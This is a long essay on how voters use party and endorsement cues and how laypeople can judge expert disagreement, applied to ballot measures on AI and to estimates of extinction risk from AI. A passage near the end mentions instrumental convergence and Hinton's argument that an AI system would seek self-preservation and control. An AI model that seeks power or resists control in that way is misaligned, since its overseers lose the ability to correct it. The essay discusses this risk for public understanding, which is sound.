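On American presidential ballots, a party label appears next to each candidate's name, so every voter gets a strong cue without effort. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Larry Bartels tested whether that cue makes up for a lack of knowledge, using surveys of the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how votes varied with political knowledge among people of similar social background, then calculated how each respondent would probably have voted if they had known as much as the best informed. On average, a person's chance of voting for a given candidate shifted by about 10 percentage points. Burnett and colleagues contrast their result with his, because he found that less informed people voted against their preferences more often.

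Errors of this kind partly cancel out in the total. If ignorance moves ten voters in a hundred from left to right and eight from right to left, 18 of them have voted differently than they would have with full information, but each side's share changes by only two points. In Bartels's simulations, the errors that didn't cancel helped incumbent presidents by almost five points and Democrats by almost two, compared with a fully informed electorate, and either amount could decide a close election.

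Scott Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). He found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been well informed. So nobody can correct for ignorance by assuming it always favours the same side. Both simulations assume that people from similar backgrounds have similar interests, which is doubtful.

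Richard Lau and David Redlawsk avoided that assumption by starting from each voter's own priorities. Their 1997 article *Voting Correctly* combined survey answers about what people cared about with information about the candidates, and estimated that about 75 per cent of voters had chosen correctly in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. A coin toss between two candidates would produce 50 per cent. The estimate also means that about one voter in four backed the wrong candidate, judged by their own priorities, in contests with far more publicity than any ballot measure gets.

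In later experiments, reported in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (2001), they ran a mock presidential campaign on computers and recorded which information each participant looked at. Nearly everyone used shortcuts at some point, especially when the choice was complicated. Shortcuts generally made a correct vote more likely among people who knew a lot about politics, but less likely among people who knew little. Optimists recommend shortcuts as a remedy for people who know little, so they need almost the opposite result. Shortcuts can mislead knowledgeable people too, as Dancey and Sheagley found in cases where senators broke with their party.

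### Guessing what a group stands for

One likely reason a shortcut would harm the people it is supposed to help is that they do not know who is sending it. When the insurance industry endorses something, voters can more or less tell from the name what the endorser sells. But many political groups have names that don't show what they stand for. Americans for Prosperity, for example, campaigns against taxes, but someone who wants higher taxes on the rich might also favour prosperity.

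Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, asked 3,178 Americans how liberal or conservative various interest groups were. Each respondent judged two groups chosen at random from the 45 that had raised the most campaign money in 2016. About 40 per cent of the answers were "don't know", and another 15 per cent were at the midpoint of the scale. Respondents were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal.

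Those who did guess tended to assume the group agreed with them. Liberals were more likely to describe a conservative group as liberal or moderate than as conservative, and conservatives made the same mistake about liberal groups. Broockman and colleagues call this heuristic projection. In the terms of the model in *The Democratic Dilemma*, people seem to assume a stranger is more likely than not to share their interests, when it would be more sensible to ignore him.

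The researchers also checked whether the mistake affects how people judge politicians. They asked 3,958 people in 2018 and 3,892 in 2020 how they would vote on several bills that had come before Congress, then showed them a real rating, out of 100, that an interest group had given their own representative. Seeing the rating did not make people more accurate about how the representative had voted. They tended to assume that a politician with a high rating shared their views. In a further study, people became more willing to re-elect a representative after learning that a group had rated him highly, even when they disagreed with that group on policy.

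If this happens outside surveys, an endorsement can leave a voter worse off than no endorsement would. A voter who has never heard of an anti-tax group might otherwise have relied on her representative's party label, but the group's praise pushes her towards someone she would oppose if she knew more. Broockman and colleagues caution that the effect might fade quickly, and that in a competitive campaign an opponent has good reason to explain who the endorser is. But candidates evidently think endorsements help, since half of those in one state's official voter pamphlet mentioned support from an interest group.

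In *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) defends voters by pointing out that legislators also rely on shortcuts for most of the bills they vote on. Nobody concludes from this that legislatures are incompetent. But legislators deal with the same lobbyists and committee members year after year and soon learn what each wants, whereas a voter may first come across a group in a leaflet the week before the election.

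### When shortcuts worked, and whether AI is similar

The California insurance vote suited shortcuts for three reasons. The measures were concrete, so the industry could clearly support or oppose them. Every driver had dealt with insurers. And the insurers' stake was obvious and largely opposed to that of the voters, who could therefore learn something from the industry's position without trusting it. The campaign was also expensive and hard to miss, which probably helped. Proposition 7 shared most of these features, yet knowing the utilities' position made no measurable difference, so these features do not guarantee that a cue will help.

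A California ballot initiative came close to providing a comparable test for AI. OpenAI proposed it in December 2025 to cover companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to for company. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, report that it would have required stronger protections for users, particularly minors, and required operators to report on those protections. The proposal still faced many obstacles before it could go to voters in November 2026. Klaus and colleagues add that voters have had little or no direct say over technologies as powerful as electricity or nuclear energy. Nuclear power is a partial exception, since Austrians voted in 1978 against opening a reactor that was already built.

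The November 2026 election had 146 statewide measures, and KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) lists "data centers and AI" among their subjects. According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), AI came closest to being directly on the ballot in measures on data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Most of the measures to restrict them passed, including 21 in Ohio. Some banned or paused data centres in a city or county, while others dealt with zoning or required approval for new sites. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban but thinks local communities should decide for themselves.

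Data centres fit the California pattern quite well. Each has a specific location, its developer has an obvious interest in building it, and the people who would live nearby know what they stand to lose. These local stakes also limit what anyone can infer from the votes. A resident might vote against a data centre because of its noise or electricity demand, and still be happy for AI companies to build whatever they like elsewhere. Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont, has cited the votes in calling for a national ban, but a majority vote in an Ohio county to keep out a data centre is weak evidence of what the country would decide on AI.

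Most of these restrictions passed, which also complicates the idea that wary voters defensively vote no. A yes vote may have been the cautious choice because it kept the neighbourhood as it was. A vote on banning superintelligence would be ambiguous in the same way. Two equally cautious people could vote in opposite directions, one rejecting the ban to keep the law as it is and the other approving it to keep the world as it is, without superintelligence.

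A measure like OpenAI's would be harder to judge than the insurers' proposals were. In 1988, a driver could do reasonably well by opposing whatever the insurance companies wanted, since much of the dispute was about her money. An AI company and a worried parent may both want safer chatbots, because a scandal would hurt the company. The company might also want mild rules now to avoid strict ones later. It could therefore sponsor either a good measure or a weak one, so the parent would learn more from a children's organisation she already knew, if it had taken a side.

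A ban on superintelligence resembles the insurance case even less. If the AI companies all opposed it, a voter would learn that it was stricter than current law, which she could have guessed from the word "ban", but not whether it was stricter than she wanted. On the earlier scale, someone who wanted regulation at 6 when the law stood at 3 would be right to reject a measure at 10, even though the industry also rejected it. To tell whether a measure goes too far for her, she needs a cue from someone whose preferred level of regulation is close to hers, so she has to know what the endorser would accept as well as what it opposes.

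Parties are the endorsers that most voters know best, but voters don't always follow them on a specific policy. Byrne (2026), in *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*, reports that in November 62.4 per cent of Nevadans approved a requirement for voters to show identification, while 51.5 per cent elected a Democratic governor who had opposed it. If everyone voted on both questions, at least 13.9 per cent of voters supported both the governor and the measure he opposed. The totals are unofficial, and they don't show whether those voters knew his position. Voter identification is also an old issue, so Nevadans could have made up their minds about it long before they saw the ballot, whereas few people have had as long to think about AI.

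## What are people doing when they follow their party?

On an issue as new as AI, a voter may hear where her party stands before she learns anything else. If she then tells a pollster that she agrees, the pollster cannot tell why. She may have inferred that a party that shares her values on schools and taxes has probably chosen an AI policy that fits those values too. She may be expressing loyalty, like a football fan who disputes every penalty against his team. Or she may have adopted her party leader's view with little thought, because she heard it first and nothing made her question it.

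Voters who follow their party for different reasons would change their answers under different conditions. A voter who uses her party's position as evidence about a policy should trust the party less if she learns that a donor wrote the policy, and should stop relying on the party once she knows enough to judge the policy herself. A loyal supporter has little reason to change her answer in either case. A voter who has hardly thought about the matter might change hers if someone got her to think about it.

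Inference has the strongest claim to count as competent. Lupia and McCubbins described this reasoning in *The Democratic Dilemma*, and it usually meets the emulation standard if the voter is right about what her party knows and wants. Someone who copies her leader without thinking may end up with the same opinion, but she won't notice if the party stops serving her interests. Loyalty is harder to classify. If a voter most wants her party to win, she would back its policy however much she learned, so she meets the emulation standard. But her support is poor evidence that she approves of the policy itself, which would matter if a government counted her support as consent to superintelligence.

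### Welfare policies with the parties swapped

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen compared the influence of party endorsements with that of a welfare programme's content. He recruited students with firm views on welfare and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a state proposal. Some read about a programme at least as generous as any in the country, which offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and two years of college fees. Others read about one at least as harsh as any in the country, which paid $250 a month and cut families off for life after 18 months. Cohen also varied the endorsement, so that the report described the programme as supported by either 95 per cent of House Democrats and 10 per cent of House Republicans, or the reverse.

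On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals gave the programme an average of 5.46 if Democrats supported it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 if Republicans supported it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Liberals did not favour the generous version any more than conservatives did. Conservatives who thought Republicans supported the programme gave the generous version 6.13 and the harsh one 4.86.

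The students could tell the programmes apart. In a second experiment, liberals who read nothing about the parties preferred the generous programme to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. When Cohen told other liberals that Democrats supported the harsh programme or that Republicans supported the generous one, they preferred the harsh one, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party just as closely as the rest.

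The students in Cohen's first experiment did not think they had followed their party. When he asked what had shaped their opinions, they rated their own philosophy of government at 5.88 out of 7 and the details of the proposal at 5.71, but the views of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.25. So asking voters why they agree with their party is a poor way to find out.

Cohen's explanation is that a party's position changes what people think a policy is. A Republican who learns that his party supports a job training scheme may assume that it teaches useful skills, when he would otherwise have assumed that it gives money away. In the last of the four experiments, the parties' positions changed both the facts people assumed about a policy and the moral values they associated with it. This is close to inferring what a policy is like from an endorsement, since people in the same party usually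 share some values. But a reader who can see the monthly payments should have less need to make that inference.

Cohen also checked whether the students had stopped thinking. He showed 31 conservatives both programmes side by side and told some of them that Republicans supported the generous one. Those students came to prefer it, but they reported reading just as closely as the others, listed about as many thoughts (6.46 against 7.50) and remembered about as many details (9.82 against 10.14). This is only weak evidence against mindless copying, because Cohen analysed answers from just 28 of the students and had told everyone to expect a memory test, which would make even uninterested students read carefully.

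The reports also quoted politicians from both parties, so some students may have responded to an argument as well as an endorsement. In a small follow-up without the quotations, liberals rated the generous programme 5.20 if they read nothing about the parties and 4.07 if they read that Democrats opposed it. Their party's opposition still lowered their rating, but to neutral rather than hostile.

One result nobody had predicted fits Calvert's argument about biased advisers. Students on both sides tended to rate a programme more highly when the party backing it was acting out of character, as when Democrats backed the harsh programme. A liberal might reason that Democrats would do so only if they had an unusually good reason. But Cohen had made up the endorsements, so no such reason existed. His experiments show how far people will follow a party, but not whether following its real endorsements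 would serve them well.

### Does it help to tell people to think?

If voters follow their party because they are not paying attention, urging them to think should weaken the party's influence. *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) reports that when the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague encouraged people to think harder about politics, the party's influence did not measurably fall, but that giving people clear information about the policy did reduce it. People may already have been thinking, but with little to think about besides the party's endorsement.

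An earlier experiment by Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook separated party loyalty from the wish to be right. They asked Americans about a 2007 energy law, telling some that they would later have to justify their party affiliation and others that they would have to justify their opinion of the law. According to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), people who expected to defend their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did, while those who expected to defend their opinion answered much like the control group.

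Reminding people of their party membership can make them follow the party more, so loyalty was not already at full strength in the control group. The instruction to justify their opinions changed nothing. That may be because people ordinarily try to be accurate, but the instruction may also have been too weak to have an effect.

Some people also give their party's answer partly for show. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber offered people small payments for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties' supporters usually disagree. The payments sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Some respondents evidently knew or suspected that the answer flattering to their party was wrong. Researchers cannot run the same check on opinions about whether to ban superintelligence, because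 they have no correct answer to pay for.

Cues do not always save effort, either. *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) reports two survey experiments that varied which parties supported a hypothetical free trade agreement. Americans who learned that their own party opposed the agreement, or that the other party favoured it, supported it less and were more likely to look for more information about trade agreements. Encouraging cues had little effect. Ma and Miles suggest that a discouraging cue about trade makes people anxious about losing out economically. They found no significant effect of such cues on opinions about tax or youth employment, so a party's warning may prompt people to read more only where they already fear for their livelihoods.

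### When leaders change their positions

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope could use real endorsements because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, including the minimum wage. They told some Americans that he supported the liberal policy, told others that he supported the conservative one, and did not mention him to the rest. Republicans moved toward whichever policy they were told he supported. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, as were self-described conservatives.

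Barber and Pope assigned the cues at random, so a result like theirs limits how competent the followers can be. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of one group support a higher minimum wage after hearing that Trump does, and 40 per cent of another group support it after hearing that he opposes it. Because the groups are alike, the same share of each would support it if they were well informed. If that share is 60 per cent, at least 20 per cent of the second group have the wrong opinion by the emulation standard. If it is 50 per cent, at least 10 per cent of each group do. Whatever the share is, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

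The same thing happens over months in real campaigns. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush wanted to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore did not. Lenz found that voters who learned where the two men stood mostly kept their candidate and changed their opinion of the policy to match his. If they had been judging the candidates by this issue, they should have moved towards the one they already agreed with.

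This weakens the case for treating an election as proof that the public wants the winner's policies. A president could win office for other reasons, persuade his supporters to like his AI policy, and then cite their support as his mandate.

Sudden policy changes by Danish parties provide clearer evidence than a campaign does. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard surveyed the same Danes five times around two party policy reversals, on unemployment benefits and early retirement. The parties' supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier views. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found that Finnish voters similarly moved towards welfare reforms that their preferred parties had initiated.

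People know far more about pensions and benefits than about most bills, so these studies make it hard to argue that voters follow parties only on obscure subjects. But a party that publicly reverses its position also explains why, and its reasons may persuade supporters that the country can no longer afford the old policy. The surveys therefore measure the combined effect of the party's endorsement and its arguments. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* describes an experiment by Seth Hill and Gregory Huber in which people had less information. They learned how the parties had split in a vote in Congress, and still shifted towards their own party's side.

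### What information and arguments can do

Facts about a policy can still influence voters who know their party's position. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, accepted that people rarely know much about a policy. But in his two experiments, when people had some information about the policy, it affected their opinions at least as much as cues from their party's leaders did, and the cues did not stop them from thinking about the policy.

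The results of these studies depend partly on how much information researchers provide. In an experiment that Adam Berinsky published in 2009, 4,019 American adults considered a military intervention in South Korea. Support was 12 to 22 per cent higher when both parties favoured the intervention than when both opposed it. Varying the reasons for it and the likely casualties moved support by only 5 to 12 per cent, but Berinsky described these in just one to three sentences. An endorsement has an advantage over such brief information because a voter already knows a good deal about her party.

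The kind of information people have also affects how closely they follow their party. A 2019 post on a London School of Economics blog describes an experiment on whether a government should rely on sales tax or income tax. Democrats would accept either if their party supported it, until they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor. The party then had much less freedom to choose a position without losing supporters. Party cues also had less influence when people could easily tell whether a policy was liberal or conservative. This fits the inference account, which predicts that voters will lean on their party while a policy is obscure and rely on it less once they understand its consequences. Many people would struggle to say whether a ban on superintelligence is left-wing or right-wing, so parties may have unusual freedom to decide that for their supporters.

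Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether Americans would discount an argument that contradicted their party's leader. The study covered 24 current policy issues and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some people who read a message also learned that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view.

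Suppose that 50 per cent of a group support a policy. An argument in its favour raises support to 55 per cent, while news that the group's leader opposes it lowers support to 40 per cent. If people ignored arguments that contradicted their leader, support among those who heard both would be 40 per cent. If the argument kept its full force, support would be 45 per cent. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found the second pattern. MIT Sloan (2023) reported that the leaders' positions influenced people's opinions, but people did not ignore or discount the arguments on the other side. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which survived several further checks.

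In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand takes this to mean that people treat a cue and an argument as separate pieces of evidence and combine them, which would make their reasoning a form of inference. The arithmetic alone cannot prove this, since the totals would be the same if the leader's position appealed to people's loyalty and the argument appealed to their judgment. But the result rules out the stronger claim that loyalty stops people from responding to the other side's arguments.

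Cohen's findings are compatible with this. He found that an endorsement had much more influence than the content of a policy. In the invented example, the leader's opposition also has twice as much influence as the argument, but the argument has the same effect with or without that opposition.

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, is harder to reconcile with the later result. They asked Americans about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to help young immigrants who had grown up in the country without legal status. They varied the strength of the arguments for and against, and whether participants read that the parties were far apart. Participants who did not read this responded to the quality of the arguments. Those who did read it moved towards their own party's position and rated the arguments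 for it as stronger. They also became more confident in these opinions, although they gave less weight to the substance.

The studies' designs may explain why their results conflict. Druckman and his colleagues gave people arguments on both sides, so a partisan could pick out the ones that suited her party. People in the 2023 experiment read a message that contradicted their leader, without the justifications that party media would normally supply, so they had only the leader's name to set against it. The later study covered 24 issues instead of two, which makes it better evidence on whether a single good argument can persuade partisans, but the earlier one is closer to a live political debate, where each side quickly gives its supporters replies. A voter might therefore learn something from a scientist's warning about AI even if her party's leader dismisses it, then lose much of what she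 learned once the party's commentators reply.

### Why attentive voters can divide the most

Experimenters make sure that everybody sees the cue. Outside an experiment, many people never hear it. John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around this fact in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes someone's opinion only if she receives it and then accepts it, so

chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting once received.

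People who follow the news receive more political messages, but they also reject more of the ones that clash with their values or come from the other side, because they know enough to notice. People who pay little attention receive few messages but accept many of those that reach them, because they often fail to notice who is speaking or what is at stake.

Suppose everyone starts out undecided about a proposal to license AI companies. People who pay little, moderate and close attention have a 20, 50 and 80 per cent chance, respectively, of receiving any given message. All three groups accept 90 per cent of the messages they receive from their own party, but they accept 70, 40 and 10 per cent, respectively, of those they receive from the other party. These figures are invented, but they follow Zaller's assumptions.

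| Attention to politics | Both parties' leaders support licensing: share persuaded, in each party | Leaders split: gap in support between the parties' followers | Only the other party speaks, in favour: share persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18% | 4 points | 14% |
| Middling | 45% | 25 points | 20% |
| High | 72% | 64 points | 8% |

When the leaders agree, attention brings people's views closer together. An attentive Democrat and an attentive Republican each have a 72 per cent chance of supporting the licence (80 per cent of 90 per cent).

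Suppose Democratic leaders support licensing and Republican leaders oppose it. An attentive Democrat has a 72 per cent chance of accepting the message in favour and an 8 per cent chance of accepting the one against. If people who accept both stay undecided, about 66 per cent of attentive Democrats end up in favour and 2 per cent against. The figures are reversed for attentive Republicans, so support for licensing differs by 64 points between the two groups. Among people who pay little attention, about 15 per cent of Democrats and 11 per cent of Republicans support licensing. This widening gap in opinion between supporters of rival parties is called partisan polarization, and the people who follow the news most closely account for most of it.

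The last column shows a less obvious prediction, that if only the other party campaigns, it wins over more people in the middle than at either end. People in the middle hear enough to be persuaded but do not know enough to resist.

Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to support it the more closely they followed politics. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still tended to support it. If the war was a mistake, the people who followed politics most closely in 1964 were the most likely to be wrong about it. Paying attention made them better at learning what their leaders thought, which helped them only to the extent that their leaders were right.

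Education shows a similar pattern, which is expected if educated people are better at recognising party cues. According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, when party leaders openly disagree about a policy, Republicans and Democrats with college degrees usually differ more than those without. Climate change and, later, COVID-19 also divided Americans by party. None of this proves that the leaders' messages caused the gap, because people with strong political views may both follow the news more and disagree more to begin with. The Danish surveys are more convincing evidence of causation because they recorded the same people changing their minds after their party did.

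The theory also helps to explain why Barber and Pope found that Republicans who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow Trump. In a survey, the researcher delivers the message to everyone, whether or not they follow political news. People then differ only in whether they accept it, and those who know little have fewer reasons to reject it. Such an experiment probably exaggerates how much a party influences inattentive people in ordinary life, where most of them would not have heard what Trump thought about the minimum wage.

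The theory implies that following political news would bring Democrats and Republicans closer together on AI while their leaders agreed, and drive them apart once their leaders split. People who ignored the news would then look more open-minded than those who followed it, mainly because they had not yet heard which side their party was on.

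## Can people follow scientists when the scientists disagree?

A voter who does not want to depend on her party can try following scientists instead. This is easiest when nearly all of them agree, because she doesn't have to choose between them. The usual example is climate change, where a typical consensus message is that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), proposed that telling people about the scientific consensus raises their estimate of how many scientists agree, which makes them more convinced that climate change is real, caused by humans and worth worrying about. Those beliefs may then make them more willing to support action. Psychologists call this the gateway belief model.

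*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured how 10,527 people responded to a message about that consensus. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but did not directly increase support for public action. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, estimates of agreement would rise by about 9 points and beliefs by 1 or 2. The message had more effect on people who started with a low estimate, including right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, so it did not drive the political camps further apart.

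*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, found much the same for beliefs. In 43 experiments on climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccination, a single message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12. These estimates don't show whether anyone's views on policy changed.

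The messages help a little by the accuracy standard. They don't directly affect policy support, but that is not necessarily a failure, because climate scientists know why the planet is warming but have no special authority on how much people should pay to slow it.

Researchers disagree about whether the last step of the model happens. The legal scholar Dan Kahan re-analysed the 2015 experiment in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017). He pointed out that people who had read the message did not differ significantly from people who hadn't, either in their beliefs about climate change or in their support for action. The original paper had reported an indirect effect on support, calculated by linking the steps statistically. But the experimenters randomized only who read the message, so the later links may not be causal. For example, people who already favour action may be more willing to believe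 that scientists agree.

### How far AI researchers disagree

Nobody could honestly write a message like the climate one about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round, gives a median answer of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent for the 2023 round.

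Five researchers who answered 0, 1, 10, 20 and 60 per cent would have the same median and almost the same mean as the latest round. Someone who heard only that "experts say 10 per cent" would not know how much they disagreed. Actual answers in the 2023 round ran from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave it at least 25 per cent. A campaigner could truthfully say that most AI researchers see at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe, and an AI company could truthfully reply that about three-quarters of them put the chance below one in four.

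For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements, perhaps because they thought the danger was real but exaggerated.

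Results also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if nobody died. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counted only AI-caused catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Its median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

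Experts may therefore disagree about the risk of catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. For example, two experts might both put the risk at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities, an expert who is 90 per cent sure of rapid progress would put the overall risk at 9.2 per cent, and one who is 90 per cent sure of slow progress would put it at 2.8 per cent. A layperson can at least find out by 2030 which of them was right about the speed.

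### Which specialists are the relevant experts?

The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who says "We are very far away" and worries more about an escaped virus. Both are AI experts in the ordinary sense, but Hubinger studies how advanced systems might go wrong, while Etzioni has a long career in building AI.

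Field's survey suggests that this difference matters. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers knew more about the theory of AI risk but somewhat less about practical machine learning. Among all the experts, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that preserving itself and gaining power would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. The experts who were least concerned about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with such ideas.

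Field suggests that clearer explanations of these concepts would help researchers communicate about safety. But worry about AI could also come first and make people more likely to become safety researchers and learn the vocabulary, much as people who believe in God are more likely to study theology. The sample had at most about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

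Academics may also have professional reasons to avoid the question. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that the field got a bad reputation for promising too much before the "AI winters", when enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and that researchers then became wary of predictions and stuck to rigorous results. The essay also describes a meeting where academics disliked speculating about the far future. A layperson should not conclude from this that they had looked into the danger and found it small.

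Surveys don't solve the problem, because someone has to decide whom to invite. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. The survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. Its leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are because of misunderstandings. Even with perfect sampling, the survey would measure the opinions of people who publish on machine learning, and they may be no better than anyone else at predicting how governments would respond to a dangerous system.

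The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest round, researchers estimated an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects as a known weakness of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are more likely to enter the field. A layperson may reasonably wonder how firmly the same researchers hold their views on extinction.

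### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggested looking at their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are a good test of whether people can follow scientists who disagree. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page by campaigners who think superintelligence would be deadly, reports that Hinton's own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50 per cent. According to Field, LeCun thinks the chance is effectively zero.

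Hinton argues that a system able to choose its own subgoals will find that more control helps it achieve almost any goal. LeCun answers that intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate, and that engineers will build in its goals and safeguards. A novice can follow both arguments, but which one is right depends on whether engineers can reliably give a powerful system the goals they intend, a technical question. Goldman thought a novice might still learn something from seeing which expert better answers the other's objections, though that may only show who debates better. When LeCun and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto in 2023, about two-thirds of the audience agreed beforehand that AI poses an existential threat, and only slightly fewer did afterwards.

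**Other experts.** The AI Impacts median of 10 per cent is well above zero and well below 50, so neither man can claim the support of most of his colleagues. Goldman also warned that extra supporters add evidence only if they would have noticed a mistake. Suppose that each expert has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and five say yes while one says no. If all six worked independently, the chance that the answer is yes is 84 per cent. If four of the five are repeating what the fifth told them, the chance is 50 per cent.

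Experts on AI risk influence one another. Hinton has often given 10 to 20 per cent in public instead of his own higher figure, to allow for colleagues who worry less. A voter who averaged his public figure with theirs would count their views twice. A chatbot doesn't provide an independent opinion either. The models tested in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* had learned from text that probably included the experts' own arguments.

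**Qualified judges.** The two men are practically tied here. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize, but the committee awarded it for his contributions to neural networks, not for his forecasts.

**Interests.** Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun worked for Meta until 2025 and then started his own AI company, so he has more to lose financially if the public turns against AI. That is a reason to discount his reassurance, but not to accept Hinton's figure. Other cases are less clear. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade calls doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the leading labs recruit. He also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews with 12 current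 and former lab employees about the dangers. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on time. Hinton and LeCun were both right to back neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on them, but both have also made bad predictions. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. In 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions like this correctly. Hinton's overestimate and LeCun's underestimate don't help much in judging who is right about extinction.

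### Anderson's checks

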